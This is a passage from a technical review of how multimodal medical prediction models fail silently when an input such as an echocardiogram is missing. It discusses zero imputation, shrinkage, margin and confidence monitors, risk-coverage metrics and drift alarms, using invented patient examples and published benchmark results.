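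If the encoder instead produces e on a scale with a mean of 2, the fitted model has the same weights, but its constant drops from 55 to 34.6 to cancel the 20.4 points that the echo now adds on average. With both inputs present, the predictions are unchanged. But if the software replaces e with zero, the predictions centre on 34.6 and the model refers almost everyone. Had the mean been −2, the constant would be 75.4, and the model would refer nobody, with predictions typically 35 points from the threshold. The shift depends on where the encoder's scale happens to have its zero, not on the patients.

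Centring the features, which means subtracting their averages beforehand, removes this shift because a zero then stands for an average echo. It doesn't make the prediction as good as it could be. Zeroing the centred echo leaves 55 + 1.4x, whereas the best ECG-only prediction is 55 + 6x. *Sharing pattern submodels for prediction with missing values* (2022) gives the general rule for linear models with normally distributed inputs. Write o for the inputs that are present, m for the missing ones, θ for the original weights and Σ for the covariances between inputs. The best prediction is

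$$E[Y \mid X_o] = \left(\theta_o + \Sigma_{oo}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{om}\,\theta_m\right)^{\top} X_o + C_m$$

When an input is missing, the best predictor from the remaining inputs gives them part of the missing input's weight, in proportion to how well they predict it, and also changes the constant C. In the example, the correlation between the ECG and the echo is 0.45, so the ECG's weight should rise from 1.4 to 1.4 + 0.45 × 10.2, or about 6. Zeroing the echo makes neither adjustment. For patients with a true ejection fraction of 30%, the predictions after zeroing average 53.5%, and nearly all are silent failures, compared with 76% under the best ECG-only predictor.

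The formulas 55 + 6x, 55 + 1.4x and 34.6 + 1.4x rank patients in the same order, so all three have the same AUROC. However, they can give different decisions for the same patient at a cutoff of 40.

A shift or rescaling of the predictions may also explain why the heart model's error rose by half without the ECG while its AUROC barely changed. Random errors of the same size should have changed the order of the predictions more. If the errors with both inputs are roughly normal and centred on zero, a constant shift of about 13 points would account for the entire increase. This is inferred from two averages in a single run, and the direction of any shift is unknown. Comparing the mean prediction with and without the ECG would probably show whether the predictions shifted and in which direction.

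The same thing happens in nonlinear networks. In *Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?*, Yi, Lee and colleagues (2019) analysed networks that receive zeros for missing values. They proved that the average output of a linear network without constant terms is proportional to the share of inputs present. The proof assumes that values go missing at random, and the effect disappears if the inputs have a mean of zero, as the echo example suggests. For common nonlinear networks, they proved only a lower bound on the average output, which depends on the same share.

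They also took one patient from an intensive-care dataset and varied how many of the patient's examinations the network received. The predicted probability of death rose with the number of examinations. They correct for this by scaling the inputs up when few are present. On national insurance records from South Korea, this raised the AUROC for heart failure from 0.783 to 0.791. This kind of shift can affect the AUROC because its size varies with the number of tests a patient has had, which changes the order of patients. The same would apply in a hospital that ranks patients with and without an echo on one list.

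A shift takes little compute to repair. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) studied a classifier that detects brain tumours in scans. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of a scan, the classifier's answers shifted towards "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. They left the network unchanged and fitted a linear correction (a matrix and a constant) to its raw outputs, so that its answer for the blanked scan matched its answer for the full one. Across medical images, text and tables, this removed much of the skew and often worked better than retraining. It worked best with a separate correction for each amount of blanking. For a two-input model, that would mean one correction for each presence mask.

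If a linear correction of the outputs is enough, the network must still be extracting useful information from the rest of the input, and only the last step is wrong. This supports the idea of a shift or rescaling, though Sridhar and colleagues blanked parts of single inputs and never removed a whole modality from a fusion model. The correction could turn 55 + 1.4x into 55 + 6x, but it would not remove the shrinkage in 55 + 6x.

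### Inputs unlike the training data

A deep network may also respond to a block of zeros in ways that a simple shift doesn't describe. Its developers trained it on complete cases, and that training doesn't determine what it should output when one branch is blank.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, tested image classifiers on photographs with small square patches blacked out. With half of each photograph missing, a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) leaned towards answers such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Black squares look a bit like a crossword, so the network was apparently classifying the gaps. Its answers changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed. A vision transformer processes an image as separate patches, so it can leave out the missing ones, and it mostly kept its original answer.

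Cross-attention also works on sets of pieces. If the software fills the echo's pieces with zeros but leaves them in the set, they are all identical. Attention weights add up to one, so the ECG side of the network still gives these blank pieces its full weight and gets the same result from them for every patient. That could itself cause a constant shift inside the network. Making the attention step skip the blank pieces avoids this, although a model fitted only to complete cases would still be handling a kind of input it wasn't fitted to.

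The classic theoretical result, from *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018), is that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% as almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. A ReLU network is built from units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. As an input is scaled up, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from there the outputs change linearly with the multiplier. In a classifier, the gaps between the classes usually grow as well, which raises the confidence. By the same argument, if a network outputs an ejection fraction, its estimate usually increases or decreases without limit, and its margin grows without limit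 too.

Hein and colleagues showed that rescaling the confidence afterwards can't fix this, and proposed training the network to be unconfident on noise. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the classifier and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence. The original theorem covers only ReLU-type networks, and many current networks use a smoother unit called GELU. A single GELU unit levels off in one direction, but when Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a whole GELU network in *Exactness at Inference*, they found that its output didn't level off in either direction.

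None of this applies directly to a missing modality. The theorem is about inputs that grow without limit, whereas zeroing a branch makes the input smaller. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't strictly cover even ordinary images, because their pixel values are bounded. Zeros can still be far from the data, since an embedding of 1,024 numbers with a typical size of 1 lies at a distance of about 32 from zero. The theorem shows that a network can be very confident about unfamiliar input, but it doesn't establish what the network outputs at zero or that a missing echo makes it very confident.

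In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions on eight datasets of images and text moved towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This is nearly the opposite of runaway outputs. The constant was close to the best answer possible without looking at the input, which is the average outcome for a model trained on squared error. This seems to happen because unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's built-in constants dominate the output. When Kang and colleagues calculated the output for an internal signal of zero, it nearly matched that best answer. They also found exceptions, such as images altered on purpose to fool the network.

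That calculation is the closest analogue to a zeroed branch, except that the heart model still has its other input. It isn't good news for a margin monitor. An ejection-fraction model that falls back to the average gives an estimate of about 55, well clear of 40, so the result is shrinkage again by another route. A yes-or-no classifier falls back to the share of positive cases in its training data. If that share is half, the failures are loud. If it is 10%, the classifier in effect answers "no" with 90% confidence. (Whether the confidence of real classifiers falls when they lose an input is a separate question, and researchers have measured it.)

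The heart model's large error without the echo suggests that it does something worse than predict the average. Its predictions may shift in a simple way, become erratic on inputs unlike those it was trained on, or both, and the published averages are not enough to tell which.

### How much design and training help

Filling gaps with zeros is not harmful in itself. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021) proves that almost any way of filling in missing values can lead to the best possible predictions if a sufficiently flexible model is then trained on the filled-in data. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so practical models may fall well short of the best possible predictions.

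In *MuteBench*, the broadest comparison for medical signals, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six fusion models on nine datasets. The datasets contained over 125,000 samples in total and included heart recordings, sleep recordings, intensive-care records and signals from wearable sensors. In one set of tests, they removed each channel with a probability of 20% or 50%, always keeping at least one. In another, they cut stretches of time out of the channels. They used three random seeds per setting, for a total of 810 runs.

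Averaging their results over the nine datasets gives the following losses when each channel has a 50% chance of being missing:

| Type of model | How it combines channels | Mean loss of AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-specific (1 model) | One encoder for all channels plus one for each | 0.019 |
| Channel-independent (2 models) | Encodes each channel separately | 0.038 |
| Mixture of experts (3 models) | Sends inputs to specialised subnetworks | 0.068 |

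Zheng and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that channel-independent models are the most stable. They reason that a missing channel can't corrupt the encoding of the others, but the shared-specific model lost less AUROC on eight of the nine datasets. On one of those eight, a set of intensive-care records, its small loss means nothing because it had often collapsed to giving every patient the same answer. The mixtures of experts did worst on all but one dataset. One of them, FuseMoE, ignores missing channels in its attention step and still fell from 0.937 to 0.780 on a fall-detection task, so ignoring them isn't enough by itself.

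Filling in the missing channels with a generative model didn't help either. On a dataset of 12-lead ECGs, it lowered the average AUROC of each of the three models Zheng and colleagues tried, by up to 0.028. Their generator reconstructed each lead without using the others, so when a lead was missing entirely, it had no data from which to reconstruct it. A generator that used the other leads might do better.

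One of the six models, Maestro, was trained with modality dropout at a rate that rose to 40%. On the intensive-care records where the shared-specific model collapsed, Maestro's AUROC fell by 0.098 at a 50% missing rate, while FuseMoE's fell by 0.190. But on a dataset of everyday activities recorded by wearable sensors, Maestro's score fell by 0.092 at the same rate, the largest drop of any model, after falling by only 0.025 at 20%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the training protects a model only up to the highest dropout rate it was trained with. Assuming so is a sensible precaution, but the evidence for a sharp limit is weak, because a 50% rate exceeds the 40% maximum on every dataset and Maestro was the worst model on only some of them.

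MuteBench doesn't test what happened to the heart model. All six of its models had trained on inputs with zeros in place of missing channels, and five had trained with the same pattern of missing channels they faced in the test. Each "modality" in these tests is also a single channel, often one of twelve ECG leads recording the same heartbeat, and losing one lead is much milder than losing an echocardiogram.

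The benchmark doesn't measure how silent the failures are. It reports AUROC and F1, a score that depends on the actual decisions, but not how far the wrong predictions were from a threshold. The gap between the two scores may still be a sign of shrinkage. On the everyday activities, Flex-MoE lost 0.152 of F1 at a 50% missing rate but only 0.054 of AUROC. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's tendency to choose the most common class when it lacks an input, which is how shrinkage would look in a classifier.

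### The chance that a decision is wrong

If the true value is normally distributed around the prediction f, the margin can be converted into a probability of error. Let σ be the residual standard deviation for the modalities that are present. The decision is wrong if the true value lies on the other side of the threshold τ, which has probability

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|f-\tau|}{\sigma}\right)$$

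where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With a margin of 10 points, the chance of a wrong decision is 11% if σ is 8 and 24% if σ is 14. To get back to 11% with σ at 14, the margin would have to be 17.5. In the invented example, where σ is 10.4 without the echo, a prediction of 48.75 passes a monitor with κ = 5, and yet one in five patients with that prediction has an ejection fraction of 40 or less.

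A version for yes-or-no outcomes follows from the analysis in *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works* (2025). Suppose the probability of "yes" given all inputs is Φ(score), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. When some inputs are missing, part of the score is unknown. If that part is normally distributed with variance s², which depends on which inputs are missing, the best available probability is Φ(u/√(1 + s²)), where u is the expected score. A score of 2 gives a probability of 98% when all inputs are present, but an expected score of 2 gives only 84% if s² is 3.

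Both formulas assume that the prediction is right on average given the remaining inputs, which is true for pure shrinkage but not for a model with a shift. Suppose zeroing an input pushes every estimate up by 13 points. Patients with an estimate of 50 then have an average ejection fraction of 37. If σ is 14, the decision not to refer them is wrong 58% of the time, but the formula gives 24%. Developers can estimate both the shift and σ for each presence mask by hiding inputs in complete test cases, and they need to correct the shift before using the formula.

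## How many failures a monitor catches for a given number of alarms

A margin monitor, like any error detector, catches more errors when it raises more alarms. In the invented population, 10.5% of decisions are wrong without a monitor when the threshold is 40 and the decisions use the best possible prediction from an ECG that has a correlation of 0.5 with ejection fraction.

| Flag width κ | Patients flagged | Wrong decisions caught | Flags that are false alarms | Unflagged decisions that are wrong |
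|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 18% | 60% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 20% | 51% | 74% | 6.4% |
| 15 | 50% | 83% | 83% | 3.5% |

To catch half of the wrong decisions, a clinic has to review one patient in five, and about three quarters of those reviews are unnecessary. Reviewing a random fifth of patients would catch only a fifth of the errors.

### Risk-coverage curves

Most research on this trade-off concerns classifiers with a confidence score. In selective prediction, the model answers if its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the case to a human. Coverage is the share of cases that the monitor lets through, and risk is the share of wrong decisions among them. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage at every confidence cutoff.

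Here are ten invented patients in order of margin. Each row gives the coverage and risk if the monitor lets through that patient and everyone above them, and flags the rest.

| Margin | Decision | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 18 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 15 | Wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 14 | Right | 40% | 25% |
| 11 | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 9 | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | Right | 70% | 14% |
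| 6 | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 3 | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 1 | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

With κ = 5, the monitor flags the last two patients, and two of the other eight decisions are wrong. Raising κ to 7 catches one more error and lowers the risk to 14%. The risk rises again at higher κ. With κ = 15, only three patients pass and one of their decisions is wrong, so the risk is higher than with no monitor. This happens because of the confident mistake at 15 points, the kind of error a missing input can cause.

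The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) condenses the curve into one number. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, uses the simplest version, in which R_k is the risk when the k most confident cases pass:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

For the ten patients, AURC is the average of the last column, 18.7%, and lower is better. Flagging patients at random would give 30% on average, and a perfect monitor, which flags all three errors first, would give 6.5%. AURC therefore depends on both how often the model is wrong and how well the monitor sorts the model's decisions. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends AURC because it measures both, since a new confidence score can change how the model trains and so cause new failures.

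Two years later, a team with several of the same members showed that AURC gives very confident errors too much weight (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*). If the mistake at 15 points had the largest margin of the ten instead of the third largest, the AURC would rise from 18.7% to 33.7%, worse than random flagging. Yet every monitor that passes at least three patients would catch the same errors as before. Their replacement, AUGRC, which divides the unflagged errors by all patients instead of only the unflagged ones, would rise only from 12% to 14%. The new measure changed the ranking of confidence scores on five of their six datasets.

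*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) uses a variant of AURC precisely because it gives extra weight to confident errors, and reports that AUGRC produces much the same ranking (a correlation of 0.91). For a clinic with a fixed review budget, Traub and colleagues seem to have the better case in treating that extra weight as a flaw. If the clinic can flag only a fifth of its patients, mistakes at 15 and 21 points both go unflagged.

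Another common measure, FPR95, is closer to the silent rate. It is the share of errors left unflagged when the cutoff lets 95% of the correct cases pass. (FPR stands for "false positive rate", which is confusing because "positive" here means a correct prediction.) Among the ten patients, all seven correct decisions must pass to reach 95%, so κ can't exceed 3. Two of the three errors then pass as well, giving an FPR95 of 67%. Unlike the silent rate, FPR95 counts every error, but its advantage is that it sets the false alarm rate in advance.

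Researchers also report an AUROC for error detection, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.71 for the ten patients.

### The benchmarks of 2022 and 2023

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on four tasks. The simplest was softmax confidence, the largest of the class probabilities that a classifier outputs. Others averaged the output over several runs with random units switched off, or trained an additional network to estimate the confidence. The tests used images similar to the training data, artificially corrupted images, images from a hospital or laboratory batch left out of training, and types of lesion left out of training. Softmax confidence gave these AURC values:

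| Task | No shift | Corrupted images | New hospital or batch | Unseen lesion type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3% | 18.6% | 23.1% | – |
| Dermoscopy (magnified skin images) | 0.544% | 0.913% | 0.799% | 49.3% |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3% | 55.6% | 32.4% | – |
| Lung nodules on CT | 6.69% | 8.18% | – | 12.1% |

The dermoscopy model classifies lesions as benign or malignant. It looks almost flawless on the types of lesion it was trained on, but on a type it wasn't trained on, its AURC is about what random guessing would give. None of the nine scores brought the AURC below 45.5%. Some of this is due to the classifier rather than the monitor, but if half of the classifier's decisions were wrong, a perfect monitor would still have lowered the AURC to about 15%.

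No score reliably prevented silent failures, and no method from the literature consistently beat softmax confidence. Averaging over several runs helped a little, for example lowering the lung-nodule figure from 6.69% to 5.80% without a shift. The best score also varied by location. One score was the best on skin images from a New York hospital but fell behind on images from Barcelona.

Jaeger and colleagues had reached the same conclusion for animal photographs, everyday objects and tissue slides, except that other scores sometimes did better on images from classes the model had never seen. They also found that rounding can cause silent failures. Computers usually store these probabilities with 32-bit precision, which rounds very high ones up to exactly 1, so a monitor can no longer rank them. For one network, rounding affected 82% of the predictions and lowered the AUROC for error detection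 from 0.95 to 0.86. Higher precision fixes this with almost no overhead.

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine scores on six medical datasets without deliberately shifting the data. The scores detected errors better than chance, with an AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset, but none consistently beat softmax. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, they still missed a large share of the errors on most datasets.

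### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have tested models with several inputs, but only with all inputs present. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, trained models to recognise 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from their records and a chest X-ray. They discarded the most uncertain predictions step by step and summarised the AUROC over all the steps. If the uncertainty tracked errors well, this "selective AUROC" should be higher than the ordinary AUROC.

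| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.681 | 0.625 |
| X-ray only | 0.654 | 0.643 |
| Both (MedFuse) | 0.739 | 0.705 |

Selective AUROC was lower for all three models. The model with both inputs still had the highest, and its drop was smaller than that of the model with records only. These averages don't support the claim by Lechuga López and colleagues that fusion substantially degrades selective prediction.

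The drop in selective AUROC may also be partly an artifact of the measure. Uncertainty is greatest when the predicted probability is near 50%, which is high for a rare condition. Discarding uncertain cases therefore removes many of the ill patients whom the model correctly ranked near the top. The ill patients who remain have low predicted probabilities and are hard to distinguish from healthy ones. The drop therefore doesn't prove that the wrong patients went to review, but the ill patients who weren't sent to review are still silent failures.

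Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, studied models that recognise actions from video and optical flow, a record of the motion between frames. On four datasets, the FPR95 was between 52% and 77% with softmax confidence and between 39% and 72% with their method. The method penalises the network during training whenever the combined confidence is lower than the confidence from one modality alone, which they had found was more common among errors.

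These figures let us estimate how many clips the monitor would flag. On the dataset with the 52% figure, the model is right about 86% of the time, so the monitor would flag about 11% of all clips and catch nearly half of the errors, leaving an error rate of 8% among the unflagged clips. On a dataset filmed in kitchens, it would flag about 10% of clips, and the error rate among the rest would be 22%, only slightly below the 26% for all clips.

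*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) is the closest test of a margin monitor. Two networks were trained on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested there, at Stanford and in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per network. When a network reported a finding, its distance from the decision threshold separated right from wrong reports with an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.69. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's reported findings were false. Keeping only the half with the largest margins lowered this to 42.1%, a modest improvement given that a radiologist would have to check the other half. The margin worked better for missed findings, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.84. Adding heat maps of the image regions that influenced the network's output made practically no difference.

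The same study shows that a threshold can fail even when the model still ranks cases well. One network found 42% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at its home hospital but only about 1 of 121 at Stanford, where its AUROC for edema was still above 0.82. The outputs had evidently shifted relative to the threshold, much as they would in a heart model that receives zeros for the echo.

*Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025) sorted chest X-rays by how sensitive the model was to small changes in the image. In the most sensitive quarter, the share of disease that the model found was 25 to 30 percentage points lower than in more stable groups. The model's confidence for patients with disease was about the same there as elsewhere, so it did not reveal the additional misses.

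### Calibration and the class boundary

A well-calibrated model may still need a better monitor, because calibration measures whether the model's probabilities are right on average, while a monitor depends on their order. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models that give identical answers. The first outputs its true probability of being right, and the second rescales that probability to between 90% and 100%. Their calibration errors are 0.02 and 0.45, but both have an AUROC of 0.82 for error detection because the order of the cases is the same. A monitor that flags the least confident fifth of cases would catch the same errors in both.

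A model that is right nine times in ten and always states a confidence of 90% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless to a monitor. The best ECG-only predictor in the invented population is also calibrated, and it has a silent rate of 82% with κ = 5. Calibration does make it possible to estimate the number of silent failures. If 1,000 unflagged decisions have a calibrated average confidence of 95%, about 50 of them are wrong, but nobody can tell which ones.

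Lechuga López and colleagues found that MedFuse had an average calibration error of 2.1 percentage points, but 49.2 points among patients who had the condition. They conclude that the average conceals severe miscalibration, but a perfectly calibrated classifier can also produce such a gap. If 10% of patients have the condition and a classifier falls back to giving every patient a 10% probability, it is perfectly calibrated, yet 90% confident in the wrong answer for every patient who has the condition. The 49.2 points are therefore better evidence of confident misses than of miscalibration. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales the probabilities without reordering them, left the selective AUROC at 0.705.

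Silent failures can appear near the border between two classes in a plot even when they lie far from the threshold. Bungert and colleagues plotted the internal numbers that the dermoscopy network computes for each image, and found most silent failures at the border between the benign and malignant clusters. A few lay deep inside the wrong cluster or far from both. Distance from this border isn't the margin, because the three-dimensional plot was made with t-SNE, a technique that keeps similar images together but distorts the distances between them. The confidence scores in that example also came from an additional network trained to estimate them, so an image at the border could still get a high score. Bungert and colleagues read this as overconfidence where the score should have been low. A wider κ therefore wouldn't necessarily catch these failures.

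### Alarms for a whole stream of cases

Some monitors don't judge single decisions at all. They compare a batch of recent cases with a reference set and raise an alarm if the two differ. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of doing this on images of digits and everyday objects. The most successful one works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the reference set and on the new batch, and keep its output probabilities.
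2. For each class, compare the two sets of probabilities with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.
3. Raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below 0.05 divided by the number of classes. The division compensates for running several tests.

They changed some or all of the new images, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing part of a class. Averaged over these changes, the method detected a shift this often:

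| Share of cases changed | 100 cases | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

Such a test could detect a wave of missing inputs, for instance after a software update cuts the link to the echo archive and the model receives zeros without anyone knowing. How quickly it does so depends on how the loss changes the estimates. In the invented population, the best ECG-only predictions have about the same average as estimates made with both inputs, but their standard deviation is 6 points instead of 10.9. By a rough calculation, the test would need about 100 cases for a fair chance of detecting this change if every echo is missing, and nearly 10,000 if one in ten is. If zeros instead push the estimates down to around 35%, the test needs only a handful of cases when every echo is missing, and a few hundred when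 one in ten is. The test therefore detects crude shifts easily but can miss shrinkage, which also causes silent failures, for a long time.

Which failures a monitor catches also depends on the reference set. If a tenth of the echoes were already missing when the hospital collected that set, the same rate of missing echoes will never trigger an alarm.

A shift in the data need not harm a model. Rabanser and colleagues found a harmless shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the sixes slant slightly differently. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), Nguyen, Shui and colleagues try to raise an alarm only when the model is getting worse. Their method, D3M, gives the classifier a last layer that represents a range of plausible models. It draws many variants from this range and records the highest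 rate at which any variant disagrees with the main model on a batch. Repeating this on random batches of normal data shows how much disagreement is usual. D3M raises an alarm if the disagreement on a new batch exceeds, say, 95% of those values, so false alarms should occur in at most 5% of normal batches.

In batches of 50 cases where a shift in the data had made the model worse, D3M detected the shift 69% of the time on heart-disease records, 74% on everyday images and 99% on tissue slides. Two older methods did better on the heart-disease records, one of them reaching 98%. In a set of hospital records, the patients changed over the years, but the model still predicted death within 14 days about as well. D3M raised no alarm there, while tests that only compare distributions raised many. When the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients over 85, the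 model got worse, and D3M raised alarms more often as the share of older patients grew.

It is unclear whether D3M would detect a missing modality. D3M relies on disagreement between the variants, and if they all predict the average when the echo is missing, they will agree while being wrong about the same patients.

Neither method can flag an individual patient. An estimate of 52% is unremarkable with or without an echo, and only the pattern across many estimates is evidence that something has changed. Rabanser and colleagues state that their tests can't show whether any given case is abnormal. After an alarm, a hospital could review the whole batch, but it may already have acted on many of the decisions in it. If the software keeps a presence mask, the mask records the missing echo for the first patient affected, so the hospital doesn't need a statistical test to detect it.

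## Whether confidence falls when an input is removed

A monitor that flags low confidence can catch errors caused by a missing input only if losing the input tends to lower confidence. In the six-patient example, removing the echo raised confidence for four patients (A, B, D and F), whose estimates moved further from the threshold, and lowered it for the other two. The four included both silent failures at κ = 5.

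In *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that a trustworthy classifier should never become more confident when it loses a modality, because more information means less uncertainty. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) uses this rule to find written explanations that stay confident as evidence is removed. The rule is correct on average but not for individual cases, which are what a monitor has to judge.

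### How often confidence rises

Let S be a set of modalities and T a smaller set contained in it. With confidence defined as the largest class probability, the rule is

$$\mathrm{Conf}(x_T) \le \mathrm{Conf}(x_S) \quad \text{whenever } T \subset S$$

Ma and colleagues measure breaches with the violating ranking rate, which is the share of deletions that raise the model's confidence. They take a test case with all its modalities and delete one at random at a time until only one is left, checking after each deletion whether the confidence rose.

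They tested two methods designed for incomplete data. CPM-Nets works with whatever inputs are present, while MIWAE first reconstructs the missing ones. They trained each method with and without a penalty for breaking the rule.

| Dataset | Inputs | CPM-Nets | CPM-Nets with penalty | MIWAE | MIWAE with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | Image features and text | 2.8% | 2.2% | 23.2% | 20.2% |
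| Handwritten digits | Six sets of features | 17.6% | 3.2% | 33.8% | 30.0% |
| TUANDROMD (malware) | Two sets of features | 23.4% | 12.6% | 39.2% | 8.4% |
| YaleB (faces) | Three sets of features | 39.2% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14.5% |
| Animal | Two sets of image features | 44.4% | 29.0% | 12.5% | 8.6% |

Without the penalty, the rate for CPM-Nets ranges from 2.8% on CUB to 44.4% on Animal. MIWAE has a higher rate than CPM-Nets on CUB and a lower one on Animal, so the rate depends on the method at least as much as on the data. Most of these "modalities" are also closely related. Both inputs in Animal come from the same photographs, processed by two different networks, so losing one is much milder than losing an echocardiogram.

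Ma and colleagues also tested MMTM, a network that combines colour and depth images of rooms. It can't run with an input missing, so they added strong noise to one input instead. Confidence rose in 57% to 58% of comparisons. Some of these increases may be due to the noise, since networks can be very confident about unfamiliar inputs.

One suspected cause of the breaches is relying too heavily on one modality. Among MMTM models trained with different random seeds, those that relied most on one modality also broke the rule most often, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.92 on two datasets. But with the other methods, the modality that caused the overconfidence differed from case to case, so giving the same modality less weight in every case would fix some cases and make others worse.

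The rate is a rough measure because an increase from 90.0% to 90.1% counts as much as one from 55% to 95%, regardless of whether the answer was right or whether it changed. For patient B, removing the echo moves the estimate from 38% to 43%, so the margin grows from 2 points to 3. That is a breach if we treat the margin as confidence, but the wrong decision is still loud with κ = 5.

### What the penalty changed

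During training, Ma and colleagues add the following penalty to the usual loss, multiplied by a weight:

$$\max\left(0,\ \mathrm{Conf}(x_T) - \mathrm{Conf}(x_S)\right)$$

If a model is 70% confident with an image and a text but 85% confident with the image alone, the penalty is 0.15. If it is 60% confident with the image alone, the penalty is zero. Penalising the plain difference, without setting negative values to zero, rewards the model for every further drop in confidence. When this version was tried, the model's confidence with a missing input became extremely small, even where the remaining input was enough for a correct answer.

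A network can reduce the penalty by becoming less confident without the input or more confident with it. Only the first helps a monitor. Ma and colleagues skip the penalty on training cases that the model gets wrong with all inputs, to avoid raising its confidence in wrong answers. They report that confidence with complete inputs stayed almost the same, which means the penalty mainly lowered confidence when an input was missing.

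The penalty reduced the violating ranking rate for every method and dataset, though often only slightly. It also made models more robust to noise. With strong noise on one of the two CUB inputs, CPM-Nets had an accuracy of 81% with the penalty and 71% without. AURC also improved, for example from 8.2% to 7.2% for CPM-Nets on Animal, but that improvement was smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

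Ma and colleagues report these AURC figures for complete inputs and only accuracy for noisy inputs, so their results don't show whether a monitor catches more errors when a modality is missing. If the penalty lowers confidence equally for right and wrong answers, a monitor with a fixed cutoff will flag more cases with a missing input, including more errors. But a monitor that always flags the least confident fifth of those cases will catch the same errors as it would without the penalty.

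### When confidence should rise

Suppose an ECG gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, that a patient's ejection fraction is above 40%. An echo then gives evidence against this, dividing the odds by 6 to give 1.5 to 1, or 60%. If the echo is lost, the correct confidence returns to 90%. A model that does this is right, even though it breaks the rule that confidence should not rise when an input is removed.

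Consider 1,000 such patients, 900 with an ejection fraction above 40% and 100 at or below it. Suppose the echo looks abnormal in 90 of the 900 and in 60 of the 100. (A real echo would be far more accurate.)

| Echo | Patients | Ejection fraction above 40% | Correct confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks abnormal | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| Looks normal | 850 | 810 | 95% |
| Missing | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

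Removing the echo raises the confidence for 150 patients and lowers it for 850. A perfect model therefore has a violating ranking rate of 15% here, and a rate of zero would suggest that something was wrong. The right rate depends on how often the inputs disagree, which varies between datasets. The rates alone don't show how many of the violations on Animal were mistakes.

The penalty is 0.30 for each of the 150 patients. A network can avoid it by raising the 60% confidence or lowering the 90%, but either change would make its confidence less accurate. Raising the 60% is worse for safety because it hides the disagreement.

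The mathematical argument for the rule concerns averages. Ma and colleagues base it on mutual information, which measures how much the inputs reveal about the answer, averaged over all cases. Adding an input can't reduce mutual information. In the example, the average uncertainty (measured as entropy) falls from 0.47 bits with the ECG alone to 0.38 bits with both inputs, even though uncertainty rises for the 150 patients whose inputs conflict. If a model computes the correct probabilities, its average confidence also can't rise when it loses an input. In the example, average confidence is 90% with or without the echo, because the echo never changes the most likely answer.

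Liu and colleagues, who studied failure detection in action recognition, also apply a result about averages to single cases. They prove that adding modalities can't increase the average entropy, and conclude that it is theoretically inconsistent for a prediction to become less confident with more modalities. The 150 patients are also a counterexample to this conclusion.

The same thing can happen when the model outputs a number. For a patient in the invented population from earlier sections with an average ECG and a rather weak echo, the model estimates an ejection fraction of 44% from both inputs. The residual standard deviation is about 5 points, so the chance that the true ejection fraction is above 40% is 79%. With the ECG alone, the estimate is 55% and the standard deviation is 10.4 points, which gives a chance of 93%. The standard deviation has roughly doubled, but the estimate has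 moved so far above the threshold that the decision looks safer.

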